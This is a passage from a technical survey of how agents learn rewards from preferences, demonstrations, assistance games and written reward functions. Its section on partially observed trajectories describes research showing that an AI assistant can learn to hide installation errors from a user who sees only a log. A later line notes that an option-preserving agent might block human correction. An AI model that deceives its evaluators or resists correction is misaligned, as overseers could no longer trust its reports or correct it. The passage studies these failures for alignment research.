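Caution also does harm in ordinary cases. In the half-monitored room, an agent that assumed the worst about every unseen reward would stay on the left and let the plants on the right dry out. Its behavior would also depend heavily on the designer's choice of lowest possible reward. If the snake were worth −0.5 instead of −10, the worst-case agent would still refuse the hidden option, even though the expected-reward agent would accept it whenever the probability of the chest was above 40%.

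The k-of-N method allows intermediate choices. Suppose the agent gives the chest a probability of 95% and takes ten draws. If it averages all ten, it values the hidden option at 0.45 and takes it. If it averages only the worst five, the value falls to −0.10, and if it uses only the worst one, the value falls to about −3.4. In both of these cases, the agent chooses the gold.

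## Preference labels for rewards, trajectories for transitions

An agent that never observes rewards can still learn about them if a person judges its behaviour. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent produces two trajectories, each a record of the states and actions in one episode, and a person picks the better one. The agent learns about transitions from the trajectories and about rewards from the person's choice. The method suits tasks such as driving, where people may recognise good behaviour but struggle to demonstrate it or write a reward function for it.

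### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt posterior sampling to this kind of feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw two reward functions and two transition models from the posterior, combine them into two MDPs, and compute the optimal policy for each.
2. Follow each policy for one episode of fixed length.
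3. Ask the person which of the two trajectories they prefer.
4. Update the belief about transitions from both trajectories and the belief about rewards from the answer.

The transition belief is the usual table of Dirichlet counts. Two draws from a wide posterior usually differ, so the person compares quite different behaviours at first.

Let τ₀ and τ₁ be the two trajectories and y the person's answer. Leaving out the agent's own action choices, which are not evidence about either unknown, the likelihood of a round is:

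p(τ₀, τ₁, y | θ, η) ∝ p(y | τ₀, τ₁, θ) × ∏ P(s′ | s, a, η), multiplied over every step of both trajectories

The person's answer depends on the transitions only through the trajectories, which the agent has already observed. The likelihood therefore has separate factors for θ and η, so if the prior is a product of the two beliefs, the posterior is too. If the person declined to answer, the trajectories would still increase the Dirichlet counts, but the belief about rewards would stay the same.

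Each round of two 50-step episodes provides 100 state changes but only one preference label, so Novoseller and colleagues expect the agent to learn the transitions much faster than the rewards.

### One label for many steps

The agent cannot tell from a single answer which steps made one trajectory better, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Novoseller and colleagues assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards for its state-action pairs, and that the person's choice depends on the difference between the two trajectories' sums. The agent can then summarise a comparison as the difference in the number of times the two trajectories visited each pair.

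Suppose there are three state-action pairs, A, B and C, and episodes last three steps. One trajectory visits A twice and B once, and the other visits A once and C twice. Subtracting the first trajectory's visit counts from the second's gives −1 for A, −1 for B and +2 for C. The visit to A that both trajectories share cancels out, so the comparison provides no evidence about it.

The agent treats the answer as a noisy measurement of the difference in return, scored as +½ if the person prefers the trajectory with C and −½ otherwise. It then fits the rewards by Bayesian linear regression. Suppose the person prefers the trajectory with C, and later prefers a trajectory that visits A, A and C to one that visits A, B and C. If each reward has a prior mean of 0 and a precision of 1, in units of the noise precision, the estimates change as follows:

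| Evidence so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First comparison | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Both comparisons | 0.10 | −0.24 | 0.14 |

The first comparison lowers A and B equally because it contains nothing to distinguish them. The second puts the blame on B.

With this regression model, Novoseller and colleagues prove that regret eventually grows in proportion to S√(AT log A), with high probability, where T is the total number of steps. They believe this was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The guarantee applies only in the long run, unlike the bound Goo and Hong prove for observed rewards, and it assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another rises linearly with the difference between their returns.

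The experiments used simulated people on RiverSwim, random MDPs and Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The method clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with ordinary PSRL, which received the reward at every step. On RiverSwim, it usually did better with slightly noisy answers than with almost perfect ones, because near-perfect answers made it harder for the agent to move on from the small, easily found reward.

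### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding 10 to every trajectory's return would not change the difference between any two returns, so it would not change the probability of any answer. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal a constant added to every return. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that unlimited comparisons determine every return up to this constant, if the person sees both trajectories in full and the model of their choices is correct.

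The missing constant does not affect the choice of policy, because it raises the value of every policy equally. With fixed-length episodes, the same is true of a constant added to the reward at every step. In the example, the three estimates always add up to zero because the prior mean was zero and no comparison could change their sum. Novoseller and colleagues state that the sampled rewards converge to the true ones, but with fixed-length episodes they can do so only up to such a constant.

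If episodes can end early, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy. In Mountain Car, each step has a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, so the best policy finishes quickly. Adding 2 to each step would make every step worth +1, and the best policy would then delay finishing for as long as possible. An agent that learned only from clips of equal length could not tell these two reward functions apart, but it could if it also had comparisons between complete episodes of different lengths.

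Some noise in the answers is useful because people choose the better trajectory more consistently when the difference in return is larger, so their consistency indicates the size of the difference. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the trajectories. For example, they would give the same answers for three trajectories with returns of 0, 1 and 10 as for three with returns of 0, 9 and 10. But suppose the agent can choose either the middle trajectory or a gamble with equal chances of the best and the worst. The gamble has an expected return of 5, so the agent should take it in the first case but not in the second.

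### PSPL: old labels from an imperfect rater

Dueling posterior sampling starts without any preference data, but in practice there is often a large set of past comparisons. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, combine such a set with new comparisons in posterior sampling for preference learning (PSPL). Their agent explores for K episodes and then commits to one policy. They measure its simple regret, the difference in expected return between the optimal policy and this final one, so poor returns during exploration do not count.

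The prior for θ is Gaussian, and the prior for the next-state probabilities of each state-action pair is a Dirichlet distribution. The return of a trajectory is φ(τ) · θ, where φ(τ) is a known list of features, such as visit counts. The rater may not know θ exactly, so the model gives the rater a separate estimate, ϑ, drawn from a Gaussian centred on θ with standard deviation 1/λ in each component. The probability that the rater prefers τ₀ to τ₁ follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

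p(τ₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [φ(τ₀) − φ(τ₁)] · ϑ))

The parameter β measures how reliably the rater chooses the trajectory that looks better to them, and λ measures how much the rater knows about the true reward. If τ₀ looks better by 1, the rater picks it with probability 0.5 when β = 0, 0.73 when β = 1 and 0.99 when β = 5.

More labels reduce the effect of careless mistakes, because these vary from one comparison to the next. But more labels do not correct a rater's wrong ϑ, which affects every label from that rater. Suppose two actions each have a reward drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the rater has λ = 1. Even if the agent learned the rater's opinion exactly, it would choose the worse action 25% of the time.

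Before acting, the agent updates both beliefs using the N old comparisons:

p(θ | old data) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ₙ p(yₙ | τₙ⁰, τₙ¹, θ) × p(τₙ⁰ | θ) × p(τₙ¹ | θ)

p(η | old data) ∝ p(η) × ∏ P(s′ | s, a, η), multiplied over every step of every old trajectory

From then on, it collects new comparisons as dueling posterior sampling does. At the end, it returns the optimal policy for the most probable θ and η.

### When old trajectories are evidence about the reward

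Because of the terms p(τ | θ), the agent can learn about rewards from the old trajectories even without their labels. The rule that an agent's own actions are not evidence about θ does not apply if someone who knew θ produced the trajectories.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and both trajectories in an old comparison go left. If they came from an expert who heads for the goal 90% of the time, their likelihood is 0.9² = 0.81 if the goal is on the left and 0.1² = 0.01 if it is on the right, so the probability that the goal is on the left rises from 0.5 to about 0.99. If they came from someone wandering at random, the probability stays at 0.5. The preference label adds no information in either case, because the two trajectories have the same return.

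An expert's trajectory also depends on the transitions, so the exact term would be p(τ | θ, η), and the posterior would no longer factor into separate terms for θ and η. PSPL ignores this dependence and updates θ and η separately. Its practical version also treats p(τ | θ) as a constant, so the agent learns about rewards only from the preference labels.

A Gaussian prior combined with Bradley–Terry labels has no simple exact posterior, so the practical version approximates a draw. The agent randomly leaves out some of the data, perturbs the prior, and finds the most probable parameters given what remains. It keeps each new episode with probability 0.75 and each old comparison with probability 0.6. Leaving out a new episode removes both its label and its state changes, so the approximate draws of θ and η are slightly correlated even when the exact posterior has product form.

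### How well PSPL works

Agnihotri and colleagues bound simple regret by about √(S²AH³/K) for a fixed number of old comparisons. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of old comparisons grows, and it is smaller for more competent raters.

However, the bound cannot hold for a rater with a finite λ. It falls to zero as K grows, but in the two-action example the agent would still choose the worse action a quarter of the time after any number of episodes. The problem seems to come from a step in the proof that bounds the difference between the drawn and true MDPs using transition errors alone, leaving out the reward errors, which an ill-informed rater makes permanent.

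The experiments on RiverSwim and Mountain Car provide better support for the method. Regret fell as the old dataset grew and as β or λ increased. PSPL had lower regret than both dueling posterior sampling, which also started from the old data, and an optimistic method that did not use that data. Its regret was still lower when the agent had the wrong values of β and λ, and when the simulated rater did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each result averages only five runs.

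This robustness matters because λ is hard to estimate. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that a single environment provides only one pair of θ and ϑ to compare. β is easier to estimate, for example by maximum likelihood.

Another experiment applied PSPL to image generation, using 50,000 human preferences between pairs of images as the old data. Each trajectory was the 50-step process that turns noise into an image. PSPL's sample images scored higher than those from dueling posterior sampling. However, the labels during online learning came from the same automatic quality scores used to evaluate the final images, so the test does not show whether people would prefer PSPL's images.

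### Keeping one belief about long-run value instead

Preference learning does not require separate beliefs about rewards and transitions. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) keep one posterior over action-value functions, which give the long-run value of each action. To calculate the probability of a preference label, the agent has to recover the rewards by subtraction. If an action's total value is 10 and the expected value of what follows is 9, its immediate reward is 1.

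This subtraction requires the transition probabilities, which Feng and Fu assume are known in their main analysis and otherwise estimate from counts. Under their assumptions, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Each new policy is compared with the one from the previous episode, so the agent needs only one draw per episode. The drawback is that a long-run value holds for only one set of transitions. If the robot moved from dry ground to ice, its action values would no longer apply, although a separate belief about rewards still would.

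### ReQueST: labels for behaviour that never happened

Since labels and state changes are separate sources of evidence, a person can also judge behaviour that the agent has only imagined. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this to teach an agent about dangerous states without visiting them to ask for labels. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

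1. The agent acts at random, with nobody giving feedback, and learns a model of the transitions.
2. It uses this model to construct imaginary trajectories. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.
3. The agent plans with the learned transitions and rewards.

As in UMCNP, the imaginary trajectories add no evidence about transitions, so the agent learns only from the labels.

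In the second stage, ReQueST looks for trajectories with a high value of J(τ) + w × log p(τ). Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model, and w sets how realistic it has to be. J is one of four measures of usefulness:

- disagreement among the reward networks
- high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good
- low predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe states
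- difference from trajectories that the person has already labelled

Reddy and colleagues designed a navigation test in which real trajectories would rarely reach a trap. The agent trained in one corner of a square, near the goal, and was then tested from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that asked only about states the agent had visited learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where the start was the same in training and testing, although it worked best there with realistic queries rather than the unrealistic ones needed for navigation.

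All the labels came from simulated users, who can judge strange imaginary behaviour more easily than people might. The first stage can also be dangerous, since an agent acting at random may enter unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues argue that this stage happens only once, because the same transition model can serve many later tasks. They also suggest learning the model from safe demonstrations instead.

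### Asking only what could change the policy

An agent does not have to know every reward to choose a good policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four steps to collect food and does not know which foods its owner likes. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry, neither reaches the pear, and they differ only in whether the robot collects the apple or the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask about only those last two foods instead of all four.

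Their method, IDRL, assumes that the agent can act freely but that questions are expensive. It draws several reward functions from the posterior and finds a good policy for each. Among these policies, it picks the two, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then asks the question q that provides the most information about that difference:

q = argmax I( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ; answer to q )

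G is the return of a policy under the agent's belief, and I is the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from the answer. Suppose the apple and the corn each have a variance of 1 and the cherry has a variance of 9. The difference between the routes depends only on the apple and the corn, so its variance is 2. An exact answer about the apple would reduce this to 1, while one about the cherry would leave it at 2. A method designed to reduce uncertainty about rewards in general would ask about the cherry first.

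IDRL can use ratings of single states or whole trajectories as well as comparisons. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a simulated expert rating short clips. The table gives regret after 20 questions:

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about rewards overall | 13.3 | 17.2 |
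| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

IDRL found better policies even though its reward model was not always more accurate overall. It took about 40 hours, while the simpler methods took two or three. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than choosing questions at random on a few, including the half-cheetah.

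Ignoring irrelevant rewards is risky if the environment may change. If someone moved the pear to where the robot could reach it, the robot would have learned nothing about its value. ReQueST is designed to learn rewards that will still be useful from a new starting point. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for one environment and warn that its reward model may not work well in others.

### When the evaluator sees only part of a trajectory

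All these methods assume that the person can see what they are judging. Lang and colleagues examine what happens when the agent sees everything but the person sees only part of it. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user reads only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally or with a setting that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way.

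The person has to guess what happened. Let B(τ | o) be the probability they give to trajectory τ after seeing observations o. They compare the average return under this belief, so the labels can determine only these averages. Two return functions G and G̃ produce exactly the same labels if, for some constant c, every possible o satisfies:

∑ B(τ | o) × [ G̃(τ) − G(τ) ] = c, summed over trajectories τ

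Suppose a user who sees a successful log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid errors. The labels show that this log has an average value of 4 relative to another outcome the user can identify. A normal installation and one with hidden errors might both be worth 4, or they might be worth 8 and 0, or −96 and 104. In the last case, the best policy would be to hide errors. More labels cannot rule this out, even if the agent knows exactly how the user forms beliefs. The agent's belief about transitions still improves, because it sees its own trajectories in full.

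Partial observation does not always leave such an ambiguity. In another example, the assistant can keep a short log that shows only errors or a long one that the user dislikes reading. A short log without errors could mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant skipped it. The labels still determine every return up to a constant, because the return has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, and no other return function that fits the labels is such a sum.

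A learner that wrongly assumes the user sees everything also learns to value how trajectories look to the user. Lang and colleagues prove that any suboptimal policy this produces either makes the user overestimate its results more than an optimal policy would or gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

Lang and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with one that accounted for the user's limited view in four versions of these examples. The ordinary learner never found the optimal policy, while the other found it in three versions. The return was ambiguous in the version where it failed and in one where it succeeded, a success they attribute to luck. To resolve the ambiguity, the agent needs different evidence, such as labels from an evaluator who sometimes inspects the full trajectory.

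## Demonstrations and assistance: human actions as evidence about the reward

People can judge what an agent has done, and they can also show it what they want. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches a person act and infers which reward function explains the person's choices. Because those choices also depend on where the person thinks each action leads, a single action is evidence about θ and η together.

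### The likelihood of a person's action

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. It needs a model of how people choose. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt:

p(a | s, θ, η) = exp(α × Q(s, a; θ, η)) / ∑ exp(α × Q(s, a′; θ, η)), summed over the available actions a′

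Q is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With α = 1 and two actions whose Q-values differ by 2, the person chooses the better one 88% of the time. The likelihood depends on both rewards and transitions because Q does.

Suppose a robot sees a neighbour walk to the station by a long road instead of a short path through a wood. The neighbour may dislike the wood, or the path may be blocked. The robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, treats them as independent, and assumes that the neighbour knows whether the path is blocked. The neighbour takes the road 90% of the time if there is a reason to, and 10% of the time otherwise:

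| Neighbour | Path | Prior | Likelihood of taking the road | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the wood | Blocked | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Dislikes the wood | Open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Doesn't mind it | Blocked | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Doesn't mind it | Open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The probability that the neighbour dislikes the wood has risen to 0.64, and so has the probability that the path is blocked. The posterior is no longer a product of the two separate beliefs, because the probability that both are true is 0.32, while the product 0.64 × 0.64 is about 0.41.

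The next day, the robot visits the wood and finds the path open. Only the two "open" rows remain, and the probability that the neighbour dislikes the wood rises to 0.9. If the path had been blocked, that probability would have fallen back to 0.5. The open path changes the robot's belief about θ only by changing how it interprets yesterday's walk, since the path is equally likely to be open whatever the neighbour likes. As on the icy field, a correlation lets evidence about transitions shift the belief about rewards, but here the correlation comes from the demonstration rather than the prior. A robot that stored only the two separate probabilities would keep its estimate at 0.64.

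Strictly, the neighbour's choice depends on what the neighbour believes about the path, which may be wrong. Let η_H denote the dynamics the person believes in and η the true ones. If the neighbour's belief about the path is right only 80% of the time, finding the path open raises the probability of dislike to 0.78 instead of 0.9, because the neighbour may have taken the road by mistake. If the neighbour's belief had no connection with the truth, visiting the path would not change the probability of dislike.

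Knowing the transitions also lets the agent learn from places the person avoids. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on a 3 × 3 grid, with a goal worth 10 in one corner and a cell worth −30 on the direct route to it. The demonstrations never entered the bad cell. Methods that used the transitions inferred that its reward was low, while a method that ignored them rated the cell no worse than most others. The demonstrations did not fully determine the goal's reward. It could be slightly negative if the other rewards were negative too, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the person might have gone there to avoid further negative rewards from the other cells.

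The main practical difficulty is that the agent has to solve an MDP for every reward function it considers. Bajgar and colleagues reverse the calculation by proposing long-run values and then computing the rewards from them by subtraction. On a grid with 144 cells, this cut the time for each effectively independent sample from 246 seconds to 0.77 seconds. They also describe a version for unknown transitions, which starts from a prior that treats rewards and transitions as independent and then samples the two jointly.

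### Estimating rewards and transitions together

Demonstrations are poor data about transitions, because experts seldom take bad actions. If an expert always walks around a forest, the log contains no record of how hard the forest is to cross. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that the detour is itself evidence about the forest. Their likelihood has one factor for the expert's choices and one for what happened next:

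p(demonstrations | θ, η_H, η) ∝ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ, η_H) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, η)

They search for the parameters that maximize this likelihood, so the result is a single best estimate rather than a posterior.

They tested the method on grids made from satellite images. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in the forest, so a simulated expert had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The reward depended on reaching a goal and on image brightness, which favoured roads. The method had to learn two reward weights and 45 transition parameters.

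The comparison methods estimated the transitions from the observed moves alone and then fitted the rewards. Joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the expert's behaviour well, and its transition model was more accurate. Joint estimation also did better when Herman and colleagues applied the learned rewards and transitions to a different satellite image, where the best route could pass through terrain that the expert had rarely visited.

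In these experiments, the expert knew the true dynamics, and the method assumed this by setting η_H equal to η. The experiments therefore show that the expert's choices can improve an estimate of the transitions, but not that the method can recover an expert's mistaken beliefs.

### How accurate is the expert's model?

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the expert's own model of the dynamics, η_H. This creates an ambiguity, since an expert may choose an action because its reward is high or because they are too optimistic about where it leads. The prior limits this ambiguity by specifying how accurate the expert is likely to be:

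log p(θ, η_H | data) = ∑ [ log π(a | s, θ, η_H) + λ × log P(s′ | s, a, η_H) ] + constant

The sum runs over the observed steps. If λ is zero, the expert may believe anything that explains the choices, while a large λ requires the expert's model to agree closely with the observed transitions. Wei and colleagues search for the most probable θ and η_H, although one could also approximate the full posterior.

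They compare Herman and colleagues' method to the case where λ is close to zero. The comparison fits the method's general form, in which the observed transitions place no constraint on η_H. But in the satellite experiments, where η_H equals η, the objective is the one above with λ = 1.

Wei and colleagues varied λ on a 5 × 5 grid where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed the estimated rewards as probabilities that each cell was the target. The true target received 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10, but only 0.21 with λ = 0.001. With λ = 0.001, the learned dynamics allowed many diagonal moves towards the target, which the real grid did not permit. The method had therefore explained part of the expert's behaviour by falsely optimistic dynamics instead of reward.

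They then tested two versions of the method on three simulated robots, using ten expert trajectories and a larger set of transitions from other policies. Their algorithms outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings and came very close to the best in two more. The exception was a half-cheetah dataset with little coverage of expert behaviour, where the method may have been too cautious.

The caution comes from training with a large λ. The model has to match the observed transitions, but elsewhere training changes it to lower the return of the learner's own policy. The learner therefore plans for bad outcomes in unfamiliar states. This helps it avoid exploiting errors in its model, but it also makes η_H an unreliable account of what the expert believed about those states.

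### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the person and the machine act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant sees the state and the person's actions but receives no reward readings while it is helping. After the person takes action a_H in state s, its belief becomes:

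b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ)

Here π_H is the assistant's model of the person. The next state adds a factor P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R, η), where a_R is the assistant's own action. If the assistant knows the dynamics, this factor carries no information about θ, so the assistant can learn about θ only from what the person does. For example, the assistant learns something about what the person wants if the person knocks down a wall the assistant built, but not from the wall staying up. The starting state can be an exception because, in the formal definition, it is drawn jointly with θ. A half-built house may indicate what the person is building.

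If the dynamics are also uncertain, the assistant needs a joint belief, like the robot watching its neighbour.

Given a fixed model of the person, the assistant's problem is a partially observable MDP, an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part is θ, which never changes. As in a BAMDP, information has value, so the assistant may do better by waiting to see what the person does before committing to a step that could lose a lot of reward.

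### AssistanceZero: more than 10^400 possible goals

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so a computer could store a probability for each. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block, counting air. Only the person can see θ, the complete plan of the house. The reward is +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

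An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing in this game, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates inference from action. A neural network uses the history to predict the type of block at each location in the plan, and these predictions serve as an approximate belief about θ. The network also predicts the person's next action. A tree search uses both kinds of prediction to choose the assistant's actions. Training can compare the block predictions with the true plan, which is available in simulation.

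With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best of several PPO variants. It reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158, and together they completed 80% of the house, up from 71% for the person alone. Removing the tree search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage does not come from extra computation during the game.

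The model of the person matters because it determines how the assistant interprets each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several models with them. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions of what people did:

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
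| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded actions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built far too efficiently, and the imitation model built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues used a combination of imitation and planning to train their final assistant.

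Human participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate that expert. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of building actions participants needed. It had learned to generalise from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on human preferences between behaviours, because single steps such as moving left are hard to judge in isolation.

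### Reading an action as a signal

A person who knows that an assistant is watching may choose actions partly to inform it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much this can matter with a small building task. The person places one of the two remaining blocks, and then the robot places the other. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

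A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. It sees the person place a block at the side, which is the only correct move for A but one of two equally good moves for B. The move therefore has likelihood 1 under A and 0.5 under B. If b is the prior probability of A, the posterior is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds B. The person cannot get A built with either move, because placing a block on top would be even stronger evidence for B.

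A pragmatic robot assumes that the person has anticipated how a literal robot would respond. A person who wants B can start on top without losing reward, and doing so makes B obvious. If the person starts at the side instead, the robot's posterior for A therefore rises to 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy whenever each goal has its own signalling actions and using them does not reduce the reward. The calculation takes about as long as solving the task with a known goal.

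The result depends on the person reasoning in the same way. Suppose the person instead acts as if alone and, when building B, starts at the side half the time. With b = 0.2, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of cases, while the literal robot is wrong in only 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot is still preferable because it gives the person control over the outcome. The signal can also be weak. When b is below one third, the person's reason for starting at the side to signal A depends on the small chance that a literal robot would respond with a move that is wrong given its own beliefs. As that chance shrinks, the person must be sensitive to ever smaller differences in value.

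### A rejected proposal may only be hard to check

Many assistants propose changes and leave the person to accept or reject them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study users who cannot easily evaluate every proposal, such as a programmer faced with a sweeping rewrite of their code. In their model, the probability that the user accepts is:

p(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × [gain − ρ × g(d)]))

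The gain, which depends on θ, is how much the user would value the change. The distance d measures how large the change is, g converts it into effort, ρ is how burdensome that effort is for the user, and κ is how consistently the user responds.

A rejection can therefore mean that the user dislikes the change or that checking it is too much work. Suppose the gain is equally likely to be 3 or −1, and κ = 1. If checking takes no effort, a rejection raises the probability that the user dislikes the change from 0.5 to 0.94. If the effort of checking lowers the user's reward by 4.5, the user would probably reject the change either way, and the probability rises only to 0.55. An assistant that ignores the effort would draw the wrong conclusion about θ.

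Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one the user will probably reject. Their assistant keeps a joint belief about the user's preferences, ρ and κ, and plans two proposals ahead, taking into account what each response would reveal.

In a simulated task where the best states were hard to evaluate, this assistant reached the user's goal in 52% of runs, compared with 22% for an assistant that had the same beliefs but planned only one step ahead. In a second task, the assistant could first make a modest proposal to find out which of two goals the user preferred. It always did so and succeeded in 82% of runs. An assistant that also planned two steps ahead, but did not update its belief within the plan, never made this proposal and succeeded in 56%. The advantage disappeared when proposals were easy to check. All the users were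 simulations that followed the assumed model, so these results don't show how well the model describes real users.

### Helping someone who is still learning

Sometimes the person does not know θ either. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) model this as a bandit problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to take, and only the person sees the reward. The person's suggestions are evidence about the rewards they have seen, and those rewards are evidence about θ.

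How much the robot can learn depends on how the person reacts to rewards. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the person suggests the last option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. Someone playing alone this way would do poorly, because they would keep leaving good options after bad luck. But each suggestion reveals the previous reward, so the robot learns as much as if it had seen every reward itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can then match the best possible bandit strategy. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. A person who plays better alone can be harder to help if their choices reveal less about the rewards they saw.

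A robot that wrongly assumes a person already knows which option is best can end up with a worse estimate of the reward than it started with. Chan and colleagues measured the log-density that the robot's beliefs gave to the true θ, which was 0 under the uniform prior. After five actions by a person who usually chose the option with the best record so far, it was 0.49 when the robot used the correct model of the person and −0.23 when it assumed the person knew θ.

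When the robot had to choose between acting and letting the person act, it first tried every option so that the person could learn from the rewards, then watched what the person chose, and finally took the option it had inferred was best. The robot gained no direct information from the first stage, but that stage made the person's later choices informative. These results come from simple strategies in a world whose state never changes. Chan and colleagues also found that the robot was often unhelpful when it made the wrong assumption about how the person learns.

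### Waiting to be told

At the opposite extreme, a person's behaviour reveals nothing about θ until they state it outright. Until then, the agent's belief about θ equals its prior, whatever the agent does. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this a delayed-specification assistance game. They compare the agent to an idle taxi driver who does not yet know where the next customer wants to go but can wait somewhere convenient for many destinations.

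Turner and colleagues show that the agent should balance the average reward under its prior against its ability to pursue whichever goal it later receives. If the chance of being told at each step is p, the agent can find its best policy by solving an ordinary MDP with this reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the best return from s once the agent knows θ, and both averages are over the prior. The new MDP also has a discount factor of γ(1 − p) instead of the usual γ.

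Suppose the agent is at a fork where one branch gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives nothing. It believes with probability 0.6 that the left branch gives the reward, and it cannot return after choosing. With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of rewards is worth 10, or 9 if the agent must first take one step to reach it. R′ is 9p at the fork and 0.6 × (1 − p) + 6p in the left branch. The agent should wait if p is above 1/6, that is, if it expects to be told within six steps which branch gives the reward. If p is zero, it should go left at once, as in the two-action example without readings.

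Turner and colleagues also used the idea to evaluate an existing method for avoiding side effects, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve randomly chosen goals. In two grid worlds, the agents initially pursued a stated goal and learned a different true reward after ten steps. They were scored on 1,000 random reward functions. In the first world, where an agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out, the agent using this method scored higher on 78% of the functions. In the second, where an agent could bump into a walking person, it scored higher on only 49%, although its average score was slightly higher.

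In these games, the person states θ at a time the agent cannot influence. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that tries to preserve its own options in a shared environment might prevent people from correcting it.

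## Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

Writing a reward function is a human action, so an agent can treat it as evidence, much like a demonstration. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. It has no penalty for lava because she never expected the robot to meet any.

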